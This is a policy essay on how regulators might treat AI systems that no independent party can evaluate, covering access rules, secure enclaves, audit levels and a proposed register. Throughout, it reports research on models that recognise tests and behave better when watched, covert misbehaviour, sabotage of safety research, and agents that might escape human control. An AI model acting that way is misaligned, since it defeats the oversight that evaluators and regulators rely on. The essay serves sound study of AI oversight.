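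There is also good evidence that models behave better when they notice a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

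Other findings weaken the premise. The same paper cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered models' internal signals and made them behave more as they would in real use. UK AISI tests whether models working as research assistants sabotage safety research, and measures how often they recognise the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that the institute's automated evaluator can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again if the model shows awareness of being tested. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, all six models behaved worse in the tests.

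Cohen expects such methods to work for a while and then fail. In his view, researchers could publish hundreds of papers on tricking agents into revealing themselves, and none would apply to an agent that saw through the trick. He may be right, but his argument means that no success with current models could refute the premise. So failures with current models are limited evidence too, because they show that models can already recognise some tests, but not that a more capable model would use this ability to hide a plan to escape.

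The premise that nobody can verify an agent's safety has some theoretical support. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can predict, for every language model connected to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation required probably grows too fast to be practical for large systems. They also show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

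These results concern the general case, and inspectors may still be able to verify a particular agent with a simple design. The results also apply to agents too weak to threaten anyone, so they don't justify banning only the most capable ones. Cohen has himself proposed a design that might avoid the problem, a "boxed" agent that works in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. Such an agent would be inconvenient for many businesses, but it would not do the long-term planning that the proposal forbids.

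Even if all the factual premises are true, the ban depends on how governments should act under uncertainty. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an agent is safe and would bring a benefit of 1, and a 1% chance that it would cause a loss of 50. The expected value of allowing it is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

This is above zero, so a government that averages over the possibilities would allow the agent. One that judges each choice by its worst plausible outcome would compare −50 with 0 and forbid it. If the loss were 100 or more, both governments would forbid it. People who think extinction is a realistic possibility can therefore support the proposal without an unusual theory of decision-making, but they need to defend the probability they assign to extinction.

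### Who should have to prove what

A more modest argument starts from unequal access to information. The organisations that build and deploy frontier systems have significant access to safety-critical information about them, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Outsiders who probe a model without permission may lose their access to it or face legal threats, according to the studies reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

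The developer can usually test most cheaply too, because it already has the weights, the computers, earlier versions of the model and staff who know how it works. If a test costs the developer $1 million and an outsider $3 million, it is wasteful to make the outsider pay, and it is unfair to leave the public with the risk because no one paid for the test. The developer can pay for the test and provide access, but someone independent should judge the result.

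People who make this argument tend to merge two burdens that lawyers distinguish: the burden of production, which is the duty to supply evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which means losing if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. A developer's access to the information is a good reason to give it the burden of production. It is a weaker reason to give it the burden of persuasion, because a developer may supply everything it has and still be unable to show that its model would never deceive anyone. Restricting the system in that case requires a further argument that wrongly allowing it would be worse than wrongly stopping it. Cohen and his colleagues make that argument for agents that could escape human control, but it would be hard to make for a program that recommends films.

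### Obstruction in Iraq

Opponents of restrictions can object that opacity is weak evidence of danger. Iraq is the best-known example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq hid some items, obstructed the inspectors and stopped cooperating in 1998. In March 2003 the US led an invasion, believing that Iraq still had such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country afterwards and published its findings, known as the Duelfer report, in 2004. The report's section *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's capability "was essentially destroyed in 1991".

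American analysts had reasons for suspicion. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed that Iraq had deceived the inspectors, though he also said he had ordered the destruction of its usable stocks. The revelations shifted the burden of proof, according to Dawn's *How proof became a burden*. Iraq then said it had secretly destroyed its hidden missiles in 1991, but the inspectors could not verify this. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that intelligence agencies may have assumed that anything not proven destroyed still existed. In 2005 a presidential commission found that analysts had skewed their work by "requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD", or weapons of mass destruction (reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005).

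Obstruction is weak evidence of weapons if a government without them would also obstruct. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had weapons, and that it would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time if it had them and 80% of the time if it did not. Seeing obstruction should have raised her estimate only to about 54%.

Saddam's government had other reasons to obstruct inspectors. It may have wanted to keep Iran unsure about its weapons, or to keep inspectors away from the services that protected Saddam. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, notes that even after Saddam told officials in August 1995 to cooperate fully, they still acted as if they had something to hide. Similarly, an AI company's lawyers or security staff could block an evaluator its executives would have welcomed.

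However, the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that engineers had plans or designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, although the limit was 150. Iraq's obstruction was therefore a fair reason to suspect that it had something to hide, but not to conclude that it had stockpiles. Its admission of inspectors before the war was probably better evidence than its obstruction. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer called that admission a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles.

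Iraq is a strong argument against estimating danger from a refusal of inspection, but a weaker one against restricting something because nobody has inspected it. The analysts erred by stating as fact something they had only failed to disprove. A regulator can withhold permission for an AI system while admitting that it doesn't know whether the system is dangerous. Unlike the invasion, a mistaken restriction could also be reversed.

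Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq could not win relief from sanctions, because further revelations made the UN less likely to lift them and continued denial kept them in place. A developer in that position has little reason to reveal anything. An opacity rule can therefore draw out information only if developers can expect the restriction to ease when they provide it, even if some of it is embarrassing.

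### The risks of letting outsiders in

Another objection is that inspection can itself create danger. Besides the risk that an evaluator leaks a way past the safeguards, anyone with a copy of the weights is one more target for thieves. Suppose each organisation holding a copy has a 1% chance of losing it in a year. If ten evaluators each receive one, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

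This might be tolerable for an ordinary product, but for a model that can break into well-defended networks, it could outweigh the value of the tenth evaluator's findings.

But evaluators don't all need their own copies of a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites proposals for structured access through controlled interfaces, and for mutual privacy, in which the developer's model and the evaluator's tests both stay confidential. The EU's rule on switching off logs already provides part of this mutual privacy. A government could also let two or three well-secured institutes work on the developer's own computers. The developer's staff and contractors already have access, so the relevant question is how much risk a few vetted outsiders would add.

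The objection is therefore stronger against public access than against supervised inspection. It also means that a refusal can be responsible, for instance if a developer turns down an evaluator with poor security but accepts one with better security.

### Explaining a model and getting access to it

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different demand, that developers explain a model's inner workings before anyone may use it in fields such as medicine or credit. It argues that the ability to explain a model should not be the deciding condition. Patients let surgeons operate without knowing how surgeons' brains work, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

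There is evidence that understanding what happens inside a model does not ensure that it behaves correctly. One clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect information about a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it. One argument for authorising a model only for a specific use is that its abilities vary so much between similar tasks. In an experiment with consultants, AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

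Their alternative has six requirements. A system's use must have a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each requirement *i* scores vᵢ = 1 if it is in place and 0 if it is not, and the overall result for a deployment *d* is the lowest score:

VC(d) = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A system that meets five of the six criteria would average 83%, but its overall result is zero, so it does not get permission. Meeting all six only makes it eligible for consideration.

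None of this is an argument against requiring outside access. Surgeons must take exams even though they can keep their thoughts private. A closed system that no independent party can check fails one of the six requirements, so under this scheme nobody could authorise its use in a sensitive field. Konrad and colleagues accept the same result where no method of checking exists. Such a system could still assist a named person who remained responsible for the decision, but it could not make consequential decisions on its own. They also concede that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to find hidden goals when checking for deception, which is a reason to give outside parties deeper access.

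Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, likewise prefer checking a system's outputs to explaining how it produces them. They classify systems by validity, meaning whether their outputs are reliable, and by whether people can explain them. They think prohibition may sometimes be necessary for systems that are neither valid nor explainable. Their scheme has no clear place for a system that is hard to explain but might prove reliable if someone checked it, so their support for banning some unreliable systems does not imply support for banning every untested one.

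### Small developers and easy tests

A testing requirement is easier for large companies to meet. If an evaluation costs $1 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for one with revenue of $10 million. Foreign developers may also struggle to find an evaluator that the regulator trusts. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that evaluation is concentrated in well-resourced places and that organisations from the Global South are consistently under-represented. A British rule could also penalise an American developer that the US government had told to wait, as happened briefly in September 2026.

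Large developers could also meet the requirement by choosing an easy test that reveals little. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) describes AI audits as typically improvised, commissioned by the vendor and not binding, with methods that differ so much that the results are hard to compare. A rule that rewarded any outside report would favor developers who shopped around for a lenient auditor over those who accepted a difficult test.

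Regulators can deal with much of this. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel recommend publicly funded data and computing for validation, particularly to help small and medium-sized companies. Exempting systems that could not plausibly do serious harm would remove most small developers from the rule. To prevent staged tests, the regulator or an evaluator it appoints could choose the tasks and keep them secret until the test begins. The remaining difficulty is that a small developer with a dangerous model may find testing expensive. The model is no less dangerous because its developer is small, so the test should still be required, though there is a good case for subsidising it.

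### Armies and developers abroad

Such a rule would leave out some of the most worrying systems. Armed forces rarely let civilian regulators inspect their weapons, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government can keep a foreign product out of its market, but it cannot stop a developer abroad from training a system. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) states the usual American worry that any move to slow US companies could give China an advantage.

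Cohen proposes restricting other countries' access to the necessary resources, or signing treaties with them and verifying compliance. Iraq offers some support for the second option. The Iraq Survey Group found that UN inspections had "dramatically impeded" the development of long-range missiles, even though foreign governments did not believe the inspections had worked. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and neither the US nor China would accept inspections on those terms.

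A rule that covers only some developers can still reduce the total risk. Suppose domestic developers account for 60 units of risk and foreign ones for 40. If a ban eliminates the domestic risk and foreign developers respond by adding 20 units, the total falls from 100 to 60. The total would rise only if foreign risk grew to more than two and a half times its original level. That could happen if the ban gave a reckless developer abroad the lead, or if people and capital moved there. The calculation leaves out the balance of power, which governments may care about more than accidents.

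The objection is therefore strongest against an outright ban on development. It has much less force against a rule that stops hospitals or power companies from relying on systems that nobody independent has checked, since this would protect people at home whatever foreign developers did.

### Publishing the weights to pass

If the law penalised closed systems, the simplest way for a developer to comply might be to publish its model's weights. Anyone could then test the model, but the developer would give up its filters and its power to shut down accounts. The *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as exposing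 the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

Closed models can be misused too. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) mentions September's revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Open models also have benefits that a safety test doesn't measure. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *MIT Technology Review* interviewed, thinks the clearest argument for them is that they prevent a few organisations from concentrating power.

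Konrad and colleagues reply that publishing a model does not authorise anyone to use it. Each hospital or bank that builds the model into its work would itself have to get that use checked. This works for organisations a regulator can find, but not for criminals, who will not apply for permission.

Outside evaluation should be necessary for some systems but never sufficient. A developer could satisfy an inspection rule by giving vetted evaluators access, without publishing anything. An open release would still have to meet separate rules on misuse. Cohen takes a similar view of open models that carry a substantial risk of serious harm, saying that some things are better studied in a laboratory than in the wild. If lawmakers adopted only the inspection rule, they would push developers towards open release, which nobody can reverse.

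### What each position must assume

People who want opacity to matter can mean three different things. They may regard it as enough to justify a restriction on any system, as enough only above some level of capability or for certain uses, or merely as evidence to weigh with everything else. The three positions lead to different decisions:

| System | Opacity is enough | Opacity is enough above a threshold | Opacity is only evidence |
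|---|---|---|---|
| A small closed model that nobody has tested | Restrict | Allow | Allow, unless there are other signs of danger |
| A frontier model whose developer refuses access | Restrict | Restrict | Depends on the other evidence |
| A frontier model whose government forbids access | Restrict | Restrict | The refusal counts for little |
| A frontier model open to evaluators, who have no reliable test for deception | No restriction on this ground | No restriction on this ground | No inference from opacity |
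| An open-weight model that is good at hacking | No restriction on this ground | No restriction on this ground | No inference from opacity |

Opacity alone is not always enough to justify restrictions, because most small models could not plausibly do more harm than the restriction would. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers can justify that a system is safe, uses GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of one that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Restricting such a model because nobody had inspected it would be pointless. Restricting every opaque system is reasonable only if the restriction is very light, such as a label telling customers that no independent party has checked the product.

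Treating opacity only as evidence of risk avoids that mistake and is the right approach for a forecaster. As a basis for law, it requires the regulator to know how often developers of safe systems refuse access compared with developers of dangerous ones, and nobody knows this. It also lacks the incentive to grant access that a penalty default creates, so regulators may have the least information about the systems that worry them most.

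A threshold is easier to defend because it bases the restriction on how much harm is at stake rather than on what a refusal is supposed to prove. But regulators must be able to apply it without the developer's cooperation. Cohen suggests a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing power needed to produce them, but in 2024 he could say only that the safe limit might lie anywhere from the 10²⁰s to the 10³⁰s of operations. The EU has settled on 10²⁵ and California on 10²⁶, and either may prove too high or too low. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, would instead base the rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences more easily in a product on sale than in one that its developer uses only in-house.

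*Safety Cases* also warns that later improvements, such as better tools around a model, can make a seemingly weak system dangerous, so developers need a large margin of safety to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe. A regulator would need a similar margin, so it would have to set the threshold well below the level at which it expects serious harm. That threshold would also cover some harmless systems, as Cohen admits his own proposal would. Their developers could avoid the restriction by letting someone test the system, if a convincing test exists.

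Opacity alone may not justify restricting the agents that Cohen and his colleagues have in mind. Their proposal resembles the threshold position, but it would also restrict the frontier model in the table that is fully open to evaluators, because their test is whether anyone can show that the system is safe. Supporters of a ban on those agents have to defend the claim that the agents would try to escape control and that no available test would reveal it. A developer's secrecy makes that claim harder to check but is little evidence for it.

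## How a category for unevaluable systems could work

To treat unevaluable systems as a separate category, a regulator would need rules for deciding which systems belong in it, how to treat them and how they can leave it. No country has such rules. Risk-management guidance and proposals for auditing AI companies already contain parts of them, but most of this material is voluntary.

### Recording what nobody has measured

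The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. In its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST asks them to document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", and to consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess with current methods. In the companion playbook, *Measure*, NIST adds that the record should justify the decision not to measure. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook, so the wording may change.

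A regulator would most want to see the justification, because lack of access, lack of time and lack of a working test call for different responses. But under the framework, an organisation writes this record for itself and need not show it to anyone.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) turns NIST's general wording into advice for developers of large models. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, tells developers not to ignore a risk just because it is hard to measure, especially if the harm could be catastrophic. They should enter it in a risk register, a running list of known risks, even if they can describe it only in words. One example is that training may have taught a model to look well behaved without making it so, which current methods of examining its internals cannot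 rule out. The profile also suggests deciding in advance which events should prompt a reassessment, such as a safeguard failing, a near miss or a capability arriving much earlier than expected.

A public register of unevaluable systems could work in much the same way. Each entry would name the system and version, the risk, what evaluators asked for and received, why they could not reach a judgement, and the date of the next review.

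One piece of NIST's advice would not suit a public register. Barrett and colleagues repeat a playbook item that treats third parties who hamper risk-mapping "as indications of increased risk". This is sensible for a hospital choosing between suppliers, since it can easily buy from another one. But a public register that did the same would turn every refusal into an official finding of danger, although refusals are often weak evidence. The register should record the refusal and let readers decide what it implies.

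### How a system gets onto the register

Neither the developer nor the evaluator should decide alone whether a system is unevaluable. A developer has an obvious reason to say its model has been tested enough. An evaluator might exaggerate what it was missing, for example if it had hoped for a larger contract. Instead, any accredited evaluator could propose an entry, the developer could reply, and the regulator could decide.

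The evaluator would first have to make a specific request. It should state the model version, the risk, the access needed, who will see the model, and how they will protect it. A developer can easily refuse a vague demand for "full access", and that refusal proves little. The regulator might give the developer 10 working days to agree or explain its refusal, then allow 20 for the evaluation, all before release if possible. An untested open-weight model would not belong in the category, because evaluators can get it without asking anyone. A model too weak to do serious harm would not belong either.

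*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration for disputes. It cites two financial auditing standards as precedents, but those standards are milder than it suggests. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, and she issues an adverse opinion only if she has evidence that the accounts are wrong. An entry on the register should mean the same as a declined opinion.

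### Grades of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* also offers a scale for how much auditors were able to check. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes as a US non-profit think tank working to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The paper, from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They differ from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed the same month, because they cover the whole company as well as the model:

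| Level | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months with one system, through an interface, plus some internal information | Skills that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, a partial view of model internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
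| AAL-3 | Several years of access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, short-notice inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they openly describe what each level would miss, and those descriptions are the most useful part of the scale for a register.

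The levels mainly measure how much auditors must rely on the company's word. They help less when the company is honest and the model is the problem. Even at AAL-3, the paper lists unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the remaining uncertainties. Alongside "no access" and "shallow access", a register would therefore need an "unreliable result" grade for systems that evaluators could not judge even with all the access they wanted. A system's grade would depend on the risk being evaluated. AAL-1 access with the safeguards off may be enough to show that a model is a capable hacker, but it would count as shallow access for evaluating deception.

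### What each grade should change

An analyst can work out how much each grade should narrow her estimate. Let p be the chance that a system is hazardous before anyone tests it, and s the share of hazardous systems that the test catches. If safe systems always pass, the chance that a system is hazardous after passing is

p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

Suppose she thinks p is somewhere between 5% and 40%, and assumes the following values of s:

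| Grade | Hazardous systems the test catches | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No access | No test | 5% to 40% |
| Shallow access | 20% to 60% | 2% to 35% |
| Unreliable result | 0% to 95% | 0.3% to 40% |
| Reliable evaluation | 80% to 95% | 0.3% to 12% |

Testing a system with only shallow access barely lowers the highest plausible estimate of its risk. Passing an unreliable test doesn't lower that estimate at all, because the test may have been unable to detect any problems. A regulator that bases its decisions on the highest plausible estimate should treat an unreliable pass as if nobody had run the test.

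Every system placed in the category should get a label in published tables and a wider range in risk estimates, whatever the reason for its placement, because these measures impose little burden. Limits on use, such as keeping a model out of power stations or requiring a person to approve its actions there, are more burdensome.

A bar on release is the most burdensome measure. It makes sense if the developer can end it by granting access, or if the expected harm is enough on its own to outweigh the burden. The regulator could apply these measures in stages, with the label on the first day, limits on use after a month and a bar on wider release after three months. If the developer is about to publish the system's weights, the regulator would have to decide on the bar before then, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

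### Inspection without handing over the model

A developer worried about theft can allow an inspection without handing over its weights. The simplest way is for evaluators to work on its premises, using its equipment, under a confidentiality agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to company takeovers, in which a "clean team" studies a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions where those secrets would create a conflict of interest. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", and focus on remote access.

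Remote access can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data from the machine's operator while processing it. The enclave can also prove to outsiders which program is running. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test questions, both approve the program, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need this protection and that earlier methods neglected the evaluator's privacy. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary interface may reveal them to the developer.

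The nonprofit OpenMined makes PySyft, software for running such tests. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains that OpenMined combines enclaves with other privacy tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI that used GPT-2, an open model, in place of Anthropic's own. The test data were also public, so neither side risked exposing confidential information.

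On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind test in which AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

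The pilot shows that the method works on a proprietary model, though a small one that was already publicly available. The evaluators could only ask the model questions, so they saw no more of its internals than an ordinary customer would. The policy organisation Pour Demain has tried to examine a model more deeply by running UK AISI's tools for studying internal signals inside an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), the company whose product it used, reports an overhead of 33 to 38%. If the overhead is similar for the largest models, it would be a poor reason to refuse deeper access.

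An enclave can also confirm which weights the evaluators are testing, a check British inspectors could not make for Huawei's software. Evaluators would still have to check that customers get the same weights.

So far, ordinary access has achieved more than enclaves have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two institutes with findings that helped the company improve its defences against misuse. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

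Reviewing a developer's methods is another option if outsiders cannot run the test themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Before release, OpenAI trained them to be dangerous to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with them. Few outsiders had the computers and expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. A review like this could move a closed model from "no access" to "shallow access", but no further, because the reviewers relied on tests that the developer had run.

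### How a system gets off the register

A system should leave the register once an independent evaluator has reliably judged its risk, even if the evaluator finds that the system is dangerous. A system found to be dangerous would then come under whatever rules apply to known dangers. If a system was listed for "no access", the developer would have to grant the request it had refused. If it was listed for "shallow access", the developer could give evaluators more time or deeper access, or let them reproduce a sample of its own tests, as they would at AAL-2.

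An "unreliable result" entry is harder to remove, because the developer may have nothing more to offer. Removing it would take a better test, or perhaps evidence from the model's internals. The developer could also show that the model would do little harm if it misbehaved, for instance because it has no access to anything important. Showing this would justify easing the limits on use, but the entry should stay, since nobody would know any more about how the model behaves.

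*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of live services continuously. Certificates would lapse after any material change, although the paper notes that there is no agreed definition of one. The register needs a similar rule for new versions. A good result should not carry over to a new version, but a refusal should, so that a developer cannot clear its record by renaming the model. Reviews every three months would suit products that developers replace that often.

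If a developer has offered access and the evaluators are late, the restrictions on its system should normally lapse, but the system should still be labeled unevaluable. The drawback is that developers would benefit from an overworked regulator, as chemical companies did in the US before 2016. For the most dangerous models, the restrictions should probably continue even when the evaluators are late.

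### Three invented systems

Take three closed frontier models, which we can call Alder, Brook and Cairn. Alder's developer refuses to let evaluators in. Brook's developer is willing, but its government forbids it. Cairn's developer gives evaluators everything they ask for, but the model recognises their tests for deception. Suppose the regulator bars all three from hospitals and power companies, which costs each developer $20 million in sales, and that giving evaluators proper access costs $2 million:

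| Model | Loss if the developer refuses access | Loss if it grants access | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 million | $2 million, if the model passes | A strong reason to open up |
| Brook | $20 million | Not a legal option | None on the developer |
| Cairn | $20 million | $22 million | A reason to refuse |

Alder is the easy case. A vetted institute asks to measure its hacking skill with the safeguards off. The developer refuses because it fears theft, then refuses again when the regulator suggests an enclave. The register lists Alder as "no access, developer refused", and the bar takes effect. If the developer later agrees and evaluators find that Alder can break into well-guarded networks, the model leaves the register and becomes subject to the rules for systems with that ability. A developer that expects this result will keep refusing if refusal brings lighter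 limits than failure, so the limits on a model whose developer refuses access should be at least as strict as those on a model that fails.

Brook's entry reads "no access, government forbade". A hospital would run the same risk with Brook as with Alder, so the same limits on critical uses are reasonable. A fine or a wider ban would hurt the developer further without producing any information. The regulator would do better to negotiate with the other government, which might accept an enclave inside its own borders or a joint test by the two countries' institutes. The regulator should ask that government to acknowledge its order publicly, and ask the developer to show that it sought permission. Otherwise a company could avoid inspection by getting a friendly government to forbid it.

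Cairn's evaluators have months of white-box access and easily measure its hacking skill. They find no deception in their tests, but the model often works out that it is being tested. UK AISI describes a real agent that worked this out from how it was deployed and what it knew about the institute's work. Cairn therefore gets an ordinary result for hacking and an "unreliable result" for deception.

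If the regulator barred Cairn from hospitals as well, the developer would have spent $2 million on access for nothing, and the next developer would have less reason to pay for it. The regulator could instead allow Cairn in hospitals on conditions that don't rely on the model's honesty. A person would approve every consequential action, an independent reviewer would read the logs, and Cairn would have no control over the systems that monitor it. This protects patients less than a ban would. If the possible harm is great enough to justify a ban despite its drawbacks, the ban should cover all three models, because nobody has shown that Alder or Brook is honest either.

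### How the scheme could fail

Developers could try to stay off the register by giving evaluators only nominal access. After three weeks with an ordinary interface, evaluators might truthfully report that they found no evidence of a danger, and customers might conclude that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues quote a warning that shallow audits can create "a sense of false assurance". A developer might also steer auditors towards its safest product while its staff use a riskier model in-house. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem "portfolio blindness". The regulator can reduce both problems by setting the minimum access for each risk in advance and by requiring every report to list what the evaluators did not see.

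Evaluators may also be too dependent on developers to report a refusal. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts, which require evaluators to get its written approval before they publish work on unreleased models. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and payment never depends on the results. But an evaluator with such a contract might need the developer's permission to announce that it could not evaluate the model. The law should therefore let evaluators propose a register entry whatever their contract says.

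Researchers without a contract have even less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside evaluators. The brief proposes "safe harbors" that would protect people who test in good faith.

Auditors can also become too dependent on one client's fees. In other fields, they may have to keep any one client below 10 or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15%, and there are few frontier developers. The regulator could instead collect a levy from developers and use it to pay evaluators that it chooses.

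Finally, the label could become so common that people ignore it, as critics say has happened with California's warnings about harmful chemicals. Readers would learn little from a label that 90 of 100 models carried. Limiting the register to powerful models would help, but almost all of them could still be labelled "unreliable result" because of evaluation awareness. An institute could instead print a single note at the top of the deception column stating that no reliable test exists for current models, and label individual rows only for models that evaluators have been less able to examine than their rivals.
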